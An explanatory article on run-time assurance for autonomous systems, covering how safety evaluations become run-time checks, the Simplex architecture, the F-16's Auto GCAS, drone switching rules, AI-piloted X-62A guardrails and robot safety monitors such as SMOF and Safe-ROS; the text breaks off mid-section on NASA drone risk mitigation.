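# Using prior safety evaluations to block or change an autonomous system's actions at run time

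## How a safety evaluation becomes a check on actions

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects its own actions, such as a driverless car, a delivery robot or an insulin pump that sets its own dose. Before deployment, engineers carry out a safety evaluation to look for ways the system could cause harm. They analyse the design, run tests in simulation and in the field, and sometimes prove properties of the software mathematically.

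A safety evaluation usually finds weaknesses that nobody can fully fix. Developers can still use the system if they add a run-time check, a separate component that intervenes before a weakness leads to harm. The check examines a proposed action (what the system would do next without intervention), or the conditions in which the system would take it, and determines whether the action may go ahead. Aviation and control engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance.

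A safety evaluation becomes a check on actions in four steps. The evaluation finds a hazard or a limitation. Engineers write the finding as a condition that an instrument or a program can measure. A run-time check measures that condition, and a measurement that indicates danger triggers a response the engineers chose in advance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of work for machines that contain large neural networks. Testing supplies the failure modes and thresholds, mathematical verification supplies the monitors and constraints, and a separate layer enforces them in operation. The paper is a research agenda and leaves open how to write the specifications and how to combine the different kinds of evidence, among other problems.

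### From a finding to something measurable

Developers of safety-critical systems usually write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each claim. The argument rests on assumptions, some of which can become false once the system is in use.

The University of York's Body of Knowledge (2019), an online guide to assuring robotics and autonomous systems (RAS), treats these assumptions as the main source of things to monitor. Under the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.6.1 Monitoring RAS operation*, developers should identify and monitor the assumptions that must hold for the system to be safe and that may fail during operation, such as there being enough light for a visual sensor. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.6.2 Defining safe system response to changes* requires developers to derive the system's response from the safety analysis, because handing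 control to an operator may be the safest response to one change and a dangerous response to another. The entry for practical guidance on how to derive the response still reads "To be determined". Where the evaluation leaves gaps, the Body of Knowledge allows developers to manage them by restricting the system at first and relaxing the restriction as evidence grows.

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that engineers extract the assumptions in a safety case into a "safety model" and build it into the system. The software would consult this model during operation to check whether the system was still within the bounds under which a regulator had certified it.

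Someone has to translate a written safety limit into a sensor reading, and the two seldom match exactly. York's current guidance, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a car that may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain. The car already has a rain sensor for its automatic wipers, so its designers use the point at which the wipers switch to rapid as a proxy for the limit. This is acceptable because the wipers switch before the rain reaches the limit. Another example is a drone that can fly in steady winds below 15 km/h with gusts up to 20 km/h. Its software applies a simpler and stricter rule, steady wind below 12 km/h, which leaves a margin for error.

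### Malfunctions and limitations

A malfunction is a departure from the design, such as a broken wire, a program crash, or a sensor that stops sending data. A limitation is a condition in which the system performs too poorly to be safe even though nothing is broken. For example, a camera may be working as its maker intended and still be unable to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun.

In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that remain when a vehicle has no such faults. ISO calls a weakness that can lead to the second kind of hazard a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. The weakness may lie in the specification or in the performance of a part. ISO concedes that one could regard these insufficiencies as a kind of systematic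 fault, but treats them separately because the remedies differ. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with deviations from it.

A run-time check has to measure different things for malfunctions and limitations. Fisher and colleagues describe a sensor that should deliver 20 updates a second. If the rate drops to 10, software that holds a description of the sensor's normal behaviour can conclude that the sensor has malfunctioned and rely on other sensors instead. Limitations can't be detected this way. A camera facing a low sun passes every self-test and delivers its images on time, but the images are not good enough. Only testing the camera in low sun can reveal this, so the check has to measure the sun's position or the light and compare it with a threshold taken from those earlier tests.

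### Four responses

The simplest response is a veto, in which the check blocks the proposed action. A veto normally comes with a fallback, the action or simpler controller that takes over, because a system such as a drone in mid-air usually can't just do nothing. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (de Niza, Andersson and Moreno) gives the example of a drone confined to a fenced area. The check passes commands that keep the drone inside unchanged, and replaces any command that would take it out with an order to hover.

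Modification interferes less, because the check changes the proposed action just enough to make it acceptable, for instance by lowering a speed and leaving the route alone. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write the general problem as a function that takes the system's state and the desired command and returns the actual command. The function must keep the system safe and, within that limit, should return a command as close as possible to the desired one.

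Both kinds of check need a definition of a safe action. An action is safe if it leaves the system inside the safe set, which contains only the states from which harm can still be avoided with the means available. An action can therefore be unsafe even if it causes no immediate harm. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, when no command can prevent the crash. In the notation of de Niza and colleagues, *s* is the current state, *α* the proposed action and *μ*(*s*) a set of actions that are safe in that state. The check outputs *α* if *α* belongs to *μ*(*s*), and otherwise outputs some member of *μ*(*s*). Engineers can sometimes compute the whole set of permitted actions from a model before the system runs.

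Scope restriction keeps a system out of places, times or conditions in which it has a known limitation, rather than checking single actions. For an automated vehicle, a restriction narrows the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate. Hawkins and colleagues describe a passenger shuttle whose long-range sensors have failed. It may continue to a safe place, but only at a low maximum speed that suits its short-range sensors. A malfunction triggers the restriction in this case, but a limitation can call for the same response.

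None of these responses changes the controller that proposed the action, whereas retraining does. Engineers might train a neural network on thousands more pictures of people in poor light and get a better detector, but the old test results would not describe the new detector. Hobbs and colleagues say a major advantage of run-time assurance is that engineers need not verify the check again when the main controller changes. This is true of a check that depends only on physics, such as how sharply an aircraft can climb, but if a threshold came from measuring a component, such as the range of a detector, engineers need to repeat the measurement when that component changes.

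Having a person approve each action would avoid the need for thresholds, but people are too slow for most of these actions. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel nearly a kilometre. People are also poor at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention, and they lose skills they do not practise. A human operator can still take over as the fallback when there is time for a handover, and ISO lists handing over authority among its measures, alongside functional restrictions.

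### The Simplex architecture

Much of this design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s so that factories and armed forces could upgrade their computers without stopping them. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant that never installed a proven process improvement because the last attempt to modify the control code had halted production. Simplex puts an untrusted, more capable controller next to a simple, trusted one, with a switch between them. The switch gives control to the trusted controller when continuing to use the untrusted one could violate safety. Engineers therefore have to trust both the switch and the simple controller (Mehmood, 2021). In a demonstration, a computer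 balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote its control software, adding any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but never degrade it.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) says the switch should reject any command that might lead to instability and allow all others. The switch therefore does not have to establish whether a command is good, which may be impossible for a complex controller. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary controller can stabilise. Engineers can calculate the limits of such a range for a pendulum or an airliner, but this is much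 harder for a system operating on a crowded pavement.

A check must also finish in time. De Niza and colleagues ran their fenced drone's check on a general-purpose logic solver, but they could not guarantee a maximum running time for it. So they added a timer that made the drone hover just before the deadline if the solver had not finished. The solver sometimes ran late in their experiments, and the timer kept the drone inside the fence.

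### A delivery robot at dusk

Suppose that tests of a delivery robot show that it detects people at 20 m by day and at 8 m at dusk. This is a limitation, since the camera is in perfect order on both occasions. The robot takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². At a speed of *v* metres per second it travels 0.5*v* metres while reacting and *v*²/(2 × 2), or *v*²/4, while braking. It can stop short of a person it has just detected if

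0.5*v* + *v*²/4 ≤ detection range.

With a range of 20 m, the highest speed that satisfies the condition is 8 m/s, the positive solution of *v*² + 2*v* − 80 = 0. With a range of 8 m, it is √33 − 1, or about 4.7 m/s, the positive solution of *v*² + 2*v* − 32 = 0.

The robot cannot measure its own detection range while it drives, so the designers fit a light sensor as a proxy. The run-time check reads the sensor, selects one of the two speed limits and compares it with the planner's proposed speed. If the planner proposes 6 m/s, at which the robot needs 12 m to stop, the check allows it by day. At dusk, the check lowers the speed to 4.7 m/s, and the robot continues along the same route.

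The sensor can be wrong in either direction, which gives four cases for the same proposal of 6 m/s:

| Actual light | Sensor reading | Speed after the check | If a person stands at the edge of detection range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day | Day | 6 m/s | The robot stops with 8 m to spare |
| Dusk | Dusk | 4.7 m/s | The robot stops just in time |
| Day | Dusk | 4.7 m/s | The robot stops with 12 m to spare, having slowed for nothing |
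| Dusk | Day | 6 m/s | The robot hits the person at 4 m/s |

Slowing down unnecessarily is a false intervention, meaning an intervention against an action that would have been safe, and it wastes some time. The last row is a missed intervention, in which the check allowed a dangerous action. The robot detects the person at 8 m and travels 3 m before it starts braking. The remaining 5 m is only enough to slow it from 6 m/s to 4 m/s before it reaches the person. If the planner had proposed the full 8 m/s, the check would have allowed that too, and the robot would have struck the person at about 6.9 m/s. For both errors, the evaluation and the formula were correct, but the check applied them to the wrong conditions.

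If a light sensor reports nothing, the check can simply fall back to the lower limit. Fisher and colleagues call it a harder problem when the sensor reports on time but wrongly, and they suggest comparing the data with what the system should expect. Here the check could look up the time of sunset and use the lower limit whenever the sensor reading doesn't match the time of day. The designers could also set the threshold for "dusk" at a brighter level than the tests require, as with the drone's 12 km/h wind rule. Hawkins and colleagues also warn of readings that flip back and forth near a boundary, and suggest holding the cautious setting for a minimum period. All of these measures reduce missed interventions but increase false ones.

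Sudden changes need separate treatment. A robot that enters a dark underpass at 8 m/s needs 1.6 s and more than 10 m to brake to 4.7 m/s, and until then it is going too fast for its detection range. The check would have to slow the robot before the entrance, which takes a map or a forward-looking sensor.

The formula assumes that the person stands still. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.4 m/s, the limit at dusk falls from 4.7 to about 3.5 m/s. The formula also assumes that the ground is dry and that 8 m is the distance at which the robot nearly always detects people, not its average detection distance. Hawkins and colleagues, discussing a similar rule for the distance between cars, require developers to validate and document such assumptions. In *Safeguarding autonomous systems*, a review of 40 papers, Müller, Jung and colleagues found published designs that depend on comparable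 assumptions. For example, one monitoring architecture for drones assumes that hazard detection is reliable and that the risk assessment made at the design stage stays valid in use.

The robot's tests stopped at dusk, so nobody has measured its detection range at night, and the formula can't be used to set a speed limit. The defensible response is a scope restriction that keeps the robot off the streets after dark. If later night trials showed a reliable range of, say, 5 m, the operator could replace the restriction with a speed limit of about 3.6 m/s.

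## Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a run-time check on the human pilot. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, says in *Auto GCAS* that the system entered service in late 2014 after nearly three decades of research by the company, NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

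Auto GCAS tests whether one particular escape maneuver would still work. A delivery robot's check can compare a proposed speed with a fixed limit, but fighter pilots dive at targets and fly low over hills on purpose. A fixed limit on height or dive angle would therefore either block ordinary missions or come too late in a steep dive.

### One escape, predicted continuously

To escape, the aircraft always rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times their normal weight. While the pilot flies, the software keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if this recovery began immediately. It compares that path with a profile of the terrain ahead, which it builds from elevation data stored on board and raises by a safety margin. The system does nothing while the path clears the profile. When the two touch, the autopilot immediately carries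 out the recovery, as Fabara explained in *Keeping the warfighter safe* (2012). Waiting longer would reduce the safety margin and eventually make the recovery fail.

Judging every action a pilot might take would be much harder than checking one recovery manoeuvre. The safe set of an F-16 contains every combination of position, speed and attitude from which some manoeuvre would still miss the ground, and it changes with the landscape. Hobbs and colleagues note that methods for computing such sets in advance generally do not scale to complex systems, but simulating one known recovery for a limited time is usually feasible. If the simulated recovery works, the present state is safe, whatever the pilot intends. A pilot attacking a ground target and an unconscious pilot can follow the same path for a while, and the system treats them alike, intervening only when recovery is about to become impossible.

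Even if the pull-up would fail, another manoeuvre, such as turning away along a valley, might succeed, so the system can intervene when the pilot already has a safe plan. Checking more escape manoeuvres reduces this problem. A related system for avoiding mid-air collisions checks nine, and experimental ground-avoidance designs for small drones and cargo aircraft check three or more. The F-16 system uses only one, but engineers could verify it beforehand and pilots recognised it from their training.

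### From crash records to design rules

Fabara reports that 34 US Air Force F-16s flew into the ground while under control between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. According to Air Force statistics cited by Lockheed Martin, such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. The aircraft were undamaged, so a check for malfunctions would have found nothing. The crashes resulted from the pilots' limitations. Pilots can lose consciousness when hard turns drain blood from the brain, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. Because disorientation is a common cause, the developers also gave pilots a way to start the automatic recovery themselves.

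The developers demonstrated the design on the F-16 in 2010 with more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. They then adjusted the path predictions, the recoveries, the altitude margins and the cockpit interface, and a new round of flight tests began in late 2011.

The design had three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements that followed. To avoid doing harm, the automatic recovery stays off when the aircraft is refuelling in the air, is flying too slowly, or has its nose too far above its direction of travel to pull up safely. It also stays off if a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, the system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To avoid interfering, the recovery stays off during landing, and the pilot can switch the whole system off.

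Hobbs and colleagues say that putting collision avoidance last proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers during development that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. It could not then prevent any collisions, so each false pull-up could do far more harm than interrupting a manoeuvre.

### How late the pull-up can start

The designers called an automatic pull-up a nuisance if it came before an alert pilot would have acted. In a 1995 study of when pilots act, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles. Each pilot started a recovery when they reached their own comfort threshold, then rated its timing and their anxiety. The researchers measured the results in "time available", where zero is the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. They decided that an automatic recovery is nuisance-free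 if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available.

A simplified calculation shows how little room this leaves. Suppose an aircraft flies at a constant speed *V*, takes one second to roll level and then immediately pulls *n* g. In a dive at an angle *γ* below the horizon, it loses *V* sin *γ* metres of height during the roll and

(*V*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*)/(*n* − 1)]

metres during the pull-up, where *g* is 9.81 m/s². At 250 m/s (about 490 knots) and 5 g, over flat ground, the recovery has to begin between these heights:

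| Dive angle | Lowest height at which the recovery still works | Greatest height at which it is not a nuisance | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10° | 68 m | 133 m | 65 m |
| 30° | 335 m | 522 m | 187 m |
| 45° | 627 m | 892 m | 265 m |

The whole safety margin must fit within the last column, including allowances for errors in the map, the measured position and the predicted path. A map error of 50 m is tolerable in a 45° dive but uses up most of the room in a 10° one. The requirements therefore call for terrain data accurate enough to keep the aircraft safe and avoid nuisance activations. Pilots can also choose between "norm" mode, whose margins suit most flying, and "min" mode, which has smaller margins for low-level flight and gives less protection.

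### The rescue of 5 May 2016

A student pilot was practising air combat over Arizona with an instructor in a second F-16. He lost consciousness in a turn of up to 8.4 g, according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016). His aircraft began to fall from about 17,000 ft with its engine at full power. The sequence below follows Jalopnik's *Watch An F-16 Save The Life Of Its Unconscious Pilot*, which draws on the magazine *Aviation Week* and the declassified cockpit video.

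| Time after the instructor's first call | Altitude | Speed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 12,320 ft | 587 knots | With the nose almost 50° below the horizon, the instructor told the student to recover |
| 2 s | 10,800 ft | 613 knots | The dive had steepened to 55°, and the instructor called again |
| Just under 4 s | 8,760 ft | 652 knots | Auto GCAS began the recovery as the instructor called a third time |
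| Some seconds later | 4,370 ft | Not given | The aircraft reached its lowest point |

Hobbs and colleagues put the recovery at less than 3,000 ft above the ground. The cockpit also played recorded warnings, "altitude" and later "pull up", but an unconscious pilot could not respond to them.

In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student told Thuloweit what happened when he woke up. He heard the word "recover", was confused for about a second, saw the ground and pulled up. Auto GCAS had already started its manoeuvre, and his pull added to it, so the aircraft's lowest altitude doesn't show how low it would have gone under the system alone. The early start still mattered a great deal, because the aircraft was losing roughly 1,000 ft every second when the system took over.

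### Saves and losses

The number of rescues has grown. In August 2016, the commander of the squadron that tested Auto GCAS told Thuloweit that it had saved four pilots. Lockheed Martin counted 10 pilots and 9 F-16s on 14 May 2020, in a post that Defence Blog reproduced. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest government total, 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that Tal Galor, the head of Lockheed Martin Israel, told a conference in Tel Aviv that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. There are more pilots than aircraft because some F-16s have two seats.

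In 2012 the Air Force projected that Auto GCAS would save 14 aircraft, 10 people and $530 million over the remaining life of the F-16. By Galor's count, the system has already saved more people than that and nearly as many aircraft.

The Air Force Research Laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 crashes into terrain. At that rate, it would have prevented about 33 of the 34 crashes from 1992 to 2004. The count of saves can't confirm the estimate because it includes only successes. Calculating the actual success rate would also require knowing how many equipped F-16s hit the ground anyway, and why.

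Some limits of the design could lead to such losses. The aircraft gets no automatic recovery when it is landing, flying too slowly or close to stalling, or when one of its subsystems has failed. The prediction also relies on stored elevations, so the pull-up may start too late if the map shows a ridge as lower than it is. Pilots can end a recovery at any time, which protects them from a faulty system but also allows a disoriented pilot to cancel a correct pull-up.

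Further problems have appeared in service, and Thuloweit reported in 2016 that the test squadron was still testing fixes. The Air Force extended the technology to the F-35 in 2019, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades on the F-16.

### Handing control back

Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is on a path that clears the terrain, then ends the manoeuvre at once. Hobbs and colleagues call this a latched design. An unlatched check gives up control as soon as its trigger condition disappears, so control can switch rapidly between the two controllers near the boundary. The pilot may still be unconscious when the recovery ends, but the aircraft is upright and clear of the ground. The system keeps running its prediction, so another dive would trigger another recovery.

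For a drone that patrols a city by itself, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, worked out an explicit rule for returning control. SOTER is a programming framework based on the Simplex architecture. Its switching program runs once every Δ seconds and uses two sets of states. One is the safe set. The other is a smaller "safer" set inside it, from which no possible sequence of commands could take the drone out of the safe set within 2Δ. The rule has two parts:

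- If the untrusted controller is flying and some sequence of commands could take the drone out of the safe set within 2Δ, the trusted controller takes over.
- If the trusted controller is flying and the drone has reached the safer set, the untrusted controller gets control back.

The look-ahead is 2Δ because the next check may be a full interval away, and the trusted controller then needs time to act. The gap between the two sets prevents rapid switching. The drone's battery check works the same way: it triggers a landing when two more intervals at the maximum rate of battery drain could leave too little charge to land, and it allows the mission to resume only when the charge is above 85 percent.

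With the untrusted controller alone, the drone finished a short course in 10 seconds but sometimes hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the trusted controller alone and 14 seconds under SOTER. Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight covering about 1,500 km. The untrusted controllers flew more than 96 percent of the time, and the trusted ones took over and averted a potential failure 109 times.

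The drone still crashed 34 times. Each time, the switching program had ordered the change in time, but the computer ran the trusted controller too late. The protection succeeded in 109 other emergencies, so it failed in almost a quarter of them. This happened in a simplified world where the obstacles stood still, the drone had a complete map and there was no wind. Desai and colleagues had proved that the drone would stay in the safe set if every program ran on schedule, but their ordinary operating system did not guarantee this. They believe a real-time operating system would prevent the crashes. The fenced drone of de Niza and colleagues faced a similar risk of late computation and had a timer to deal with it.

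### AI pilots on the X-62A

The Auto GCAS prediction depends on the aircraft and the terrain, so the same method could protect an aircraft flown by software. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has a modified F-16, the X-62A, for such experiments. AI agents piloted it in 12 flight tests in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a check for both human and AI pilots, called Guardrails, which they tested on the X-62A in September 2024. Like Auto GCAS, it keeps predicting a fixed escape, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. From the prediction it calculates a number *h*, which is large when the escape would stay well inside every limit and falls to zero when the escape would only just succeed. It then blends the pilot's command with the escape command:

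actual command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × escape command, where *λ* = e^(−*βh*) for *h* ≥ 0.

The constant *β* sets how close the aircraft must be to a limit before the blending becomes noticeable. Far from any limit, *λ* is almost zero and the pilot's command passes through almost unchanged. When *βh* is 0.7, the two commands have about equal weight, and when *h* reaches zero, the escape command takes over completely. Guardrails needs no separate rule for handing control back, because the pilot's share grows again as the aircraft moves away from the limit. It also needs less computation than filters that search for the smallest safe change to a command.

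A human pilot flew all 14 tests, spread over five flights, and deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 ft and then descend through a floor of 18,700 ft, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between them. In another, the pilot demanded far more than the permitted 4 g, and Guardrails capped the command. In its mathematical model the aircraft never overshoots a commanded g, so the cap should have been enough, but the real aircraft overshot by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues count every test as a success, but the overshoot means designers have to set the limit somewhat below what the pilot or the airframe can bear.

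The Air Force went further in April 2026, when it integrated an outside developer's AI agent into the X-62A and tested safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades, aligns human researchers*. Kohler doesn't say how often the rules intervened or whether the vehicle ever broke a limit, so the detailed results for this kind of protection still come from flights by human pilots.

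Some of Auto GCAS's settings would need new measurements before they could apply to an AI pilot. The 1.5-second criterion was based on when human pilots became uncomfortable, and preventing collisions had a low priority partly because annoyed pilots might switch the system off. An AI agent doesn't feel this discomfort, and its designers can prevent it from switching the system off. They could therefore accept more false interventions in exchange for larger margins, as long as the aircraft could still do its job.

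## Service robots and city drones: hazard analysis turned into rules

Auto GCAS guards against one hazard, hitting the ground. A robot that works around people could run into them, drop things on them or trap them against a wall, and each hazard needs its own rule. Engineers look for such hazards systematically in a hazard analysis, which produces a table of hazards, their consequences and the safety requirements meant to prevent them.

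### From a hazard table to 22 rules

In *Building Safer Robots*, Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012) developed a run-time check called the Safety Protection System as part of the hazard analysis. Their example is a mobile robot that collects parts, sometimes from a person's hand, inspects them, and puts good and bad ones on separate conveyors.

The researchers broke this job into simple steps and examined the robot's functions using guide words, which prompt analysts to ask what could go wrong. They added a checklist of things outside the task, such as glass walkways, children who climb on the robot and deaf users who can't hear its voice. They then used judgement and experience to rate each hazard by its likely frequency and severity, and wrote a requirement for every hazard in the two worst of four risk classes.

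One hazard is that the robot moves too fast while carrying something and hits a person. The requirement says that it must move at reduced speed when it is carrying an object and a human is present. As a rule, this becomes:

- **Condition:** the robot is carrying an object and detects a person.
- **Limit:** the detection has a confidence level of at least 0.25.
- **Response:** the motors switch to slow mode.

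Woodman and colleagues derive the confidence limit from the risk rating. They multiply a weight of 0.5 for direct harm to one person by a weight of 1.5 for medium severity to get 0.75. A rule that permits movement needs a confidence of at least 0.75, while a rule that restricts movement needs only 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The robot therefore slows down even on weak evidence that someone is there. For a more serious hazard, the check would act on even weaker evidence, but it would also make more false interventions.

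The system calculates these confidence levels from how closely several readings agree, so they are not probabilities. A sensor that gives the same wrong answer every time gets the highest possible score.

The analysis of the sorting job produced 22 rules. Three abort the task, 14 stop some or all of the robot's movements and five slow the robot down. Seven of the 22 came from the checklist, including those for wet floors and sudden drops. The system treats each direction of a motor separately, so a rule can stop the robot from driving towards a danger and still let it back away.

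Woodman and colleagues tested the system on a simulated robot. They injected a faulty command to drive forward 72 seconds into the task, while the robot was at the table where it collects parts. A rule had already disabled forward movement because the table was ahead, so the system vetoed the command and prevented a collision. The researchers concede that they expected this, since the rule always applies when the robot detects a table. This single veto shows that the mechanism works in simulation, but the test doesn't measure how many real dangers the 22 rules would catch.

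Over 20 trials, the system took an average of 218 milliseconds to restrict the motors after a person appeared in front of the robot. The robot travels 3.3 cm in that time at its top speed of 0.15 m/s. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, would travel 33 cm before it began to brake.

In another test, the researchers injected false readings into a distance sensor. They describe a rule that stops the robot if an obstacle is closer than 200 mm or confidence falls below 0.7, and report that the false readings triggered it. But the rule printed in the paper requires an obstacle closer than 200 mm *and* a confidence of at least 0.7. As printed, it would let the robot keep driving when the sensor failed. The software presumably followed the description, but the error shows that a correct requirement can become a dangerous rule when it is written out formally.

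### Searching for rules that still let the robot work

A hand-written rule can also be safe but useless, for instance if it never lets the robot move. *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) presents the Safety Monitoring Framework, a method from the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse that generates rules automatically and tests them for both problems. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) examines how the method performed on two industrial robots and extends it.

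One of the robots, from the French company Sterela, drives along airport runways at night and measures the brightness of the lights. The analysts diagrammed the messages between the operator and the robot, then applied guide words to each message. For example, "load map" combined with "other than" means the operator loads the wrong map, which could send the robot through a prohibited zone. They examined 1,623 such deviations, found 97 with harmful effects and condensed these into ten hazards.

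A run-time check could address only four of the ten hazards: excessive speed, collisions, entry into a prohibited zone, and failure to clear the robot off the runway in time for an emergency landing. The other six needed operating rules, such as having the control tower confirm which runway the robot will inspect, or changes to the robot's mechanical structure.

For each hazard that the check can address, SMOF works as follows:

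1. The engineers write the hazard as a forbidden state, using quantities that the robot can measure.
2. They place a margin before it. States from which the robot could enter the forbidden state in one step are warning states.
3. They list the available interventions, what each one prevents and when it works.
4. A model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of states in a model, searches for a way to assign interventions to warning states.

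A solution must prevent the robot from ever reaching the forbidden state. By default, it must also let the robot get from any state it can reach to every state that is not forbidden. Masson calls this second requirement permissiveness, and it excludes rules that keep the robot safe by paralysing it.

Masson works through a rule for a factory robot from the German company Kuka, which has an arm on a mobile base. The arm must not be extended while the base is moving faster than a set maximum. Suppose the maximum is 1 m/s, the base can accelerate at 0.5 m/s², and the brakes take effect 0.4 s after the speed enters the margin. The speed can rise by 0.2 m/s during the delay, so the margin has to start at 0.8 m/s or lower. With three speed ranges and two arm positions, the model has six states:

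| Speed of the base | Arm folded | Arm extended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.8 m/s | No intervention | No intervention |
| 0.8 to 1 m/s | Block the arm | Brake |
| 1 m/s or more | Block the arm | Forbidden state |

At first the brakes were the only intervention available, and the search found no solution. Nothing could stop the arm from extending once the base was moving faster than 1 m/s, so the check would have had to brake at 0.8 m/s even with the arm folded. That would be safe, but the robot could never travel fast, which violates permissiveness.

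Adding a second intervention, which prevents a folded arm from extending, produced the only solution in the table. This intervention has to begin at 0.8 m/s because the brakes work only if they start as soon as the speed enters the margin. If the arm could extend at 0.99 m/s, braking would start too late.

Blocking the arm reliably may require new hardware or software, which costs money. If the robot never needs to exceed 1 m/s, its designers could use the brakes alone and give up the higher speeds. Masson extended SMOF so engineers can specify which states the job requires.

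The runway robot was harder because its job takes it close to obstacles. Its light sensor sticks out to one side and passes 15 to 20 cm above the lamps. A rule that stopped the robot near any obstacle would have prevented it from measuring anything. The solution needed another laser scanner to distinguish low lamps from people, and a new intervention to prevent the robot from turning towards the lamps. A realistic model of the surroundings had 94 warning states, too many for SMOF's automatic search, so Masson wrote the rule by hand. The model checker confirmed that it was safe and permissive.

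Sometimes the engineers weakened the safety requirement instead. The Kuka robot was not supposed to tilt an open box beyond a certain angle, but the check could not stop it from gripping a box when its gripper was already tilted. The engineers first limited the rule to areas outside the storage zone, since parts dropped inside it would fall only a short distance. They later added a lock on the gripper, which made it possible to enforce the original rule everywhere.

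SMOF's developers have also applied it to a robot that feeds livestock, according to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite (2022) used a probabilistic model checker to generate a safety controller for a robot working beside a person in a prototype manufacturing cell.

The resulting guarantees hold for the real robot only as far as the model is accurate. The runway robot's model assumes that low obstacles stand still. Its designers chose the stopping distance for pedestrians moving at about 5 km/h, so someone running towards the robot could reach it before it stopped.

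### Safe-ROS and the 5 cm rule

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software that connects sensors, route planners and motors. Much of this software has never been formally verified. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) adds a small verified check to such robots and demonstrates it on a four-wheeled robot meant for inspecting nuclear sites. The demonstration uses one rule from an earlier hazard analysis, which requires the robot to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

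Two programs enforce the rule. One reads the laser scanner and requests a stop when the nearest obstacle is less than 5 cm away. The other normally passes the route planner's speed commands to the motors unchanged, but after a stop request it replaces them with a speed of zero.

Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker to prove that whenever the first program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. They replaced "immediately" in the requirement with "eventually" because the model checker can't express time limits. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the robot stops before it hits something, since even a tenth of a second's delay at 0.5 m/s means travelling another 5 cm. They also proved that the second program's logic gives stop requests priority, but for a simplified model rather than the code that runs on the robot.

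Testing therefore has to show whether the robot stops in time. In a simulated nuclear store, the planner steered the robot too close to walls and objects so often that Benjumea and colleagues had to adjust the planner's settings, and the check still intervened several times afterwards. In a laboratory, they moved obstacles from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit, but they don't report how many trials they ran or how far from the obstacle the robot stopped.

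The check and the planner also shared a laser scanner and a computer. If the scanner missed an obstacle, the planner could steer into it and the check would not intervene. Woodman and colleagues warn about such shared failures and recommend backup sensors or sensors of different types. Benjumea and colleagues intend to separate the two systems eventually.

### Live risk estimates for drones and ships

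The 5 cm rule is the same everywhere, but the danger from a failing drone depends on what is underneath it. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a NASA system for small drones over cities that takes this into account. Separate computers on an eight-rotor drone monitor a commercial autopilot and can order it to hover, fly to an assigned landing site or land immediately.

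The system uses fixed rules for several hazards:

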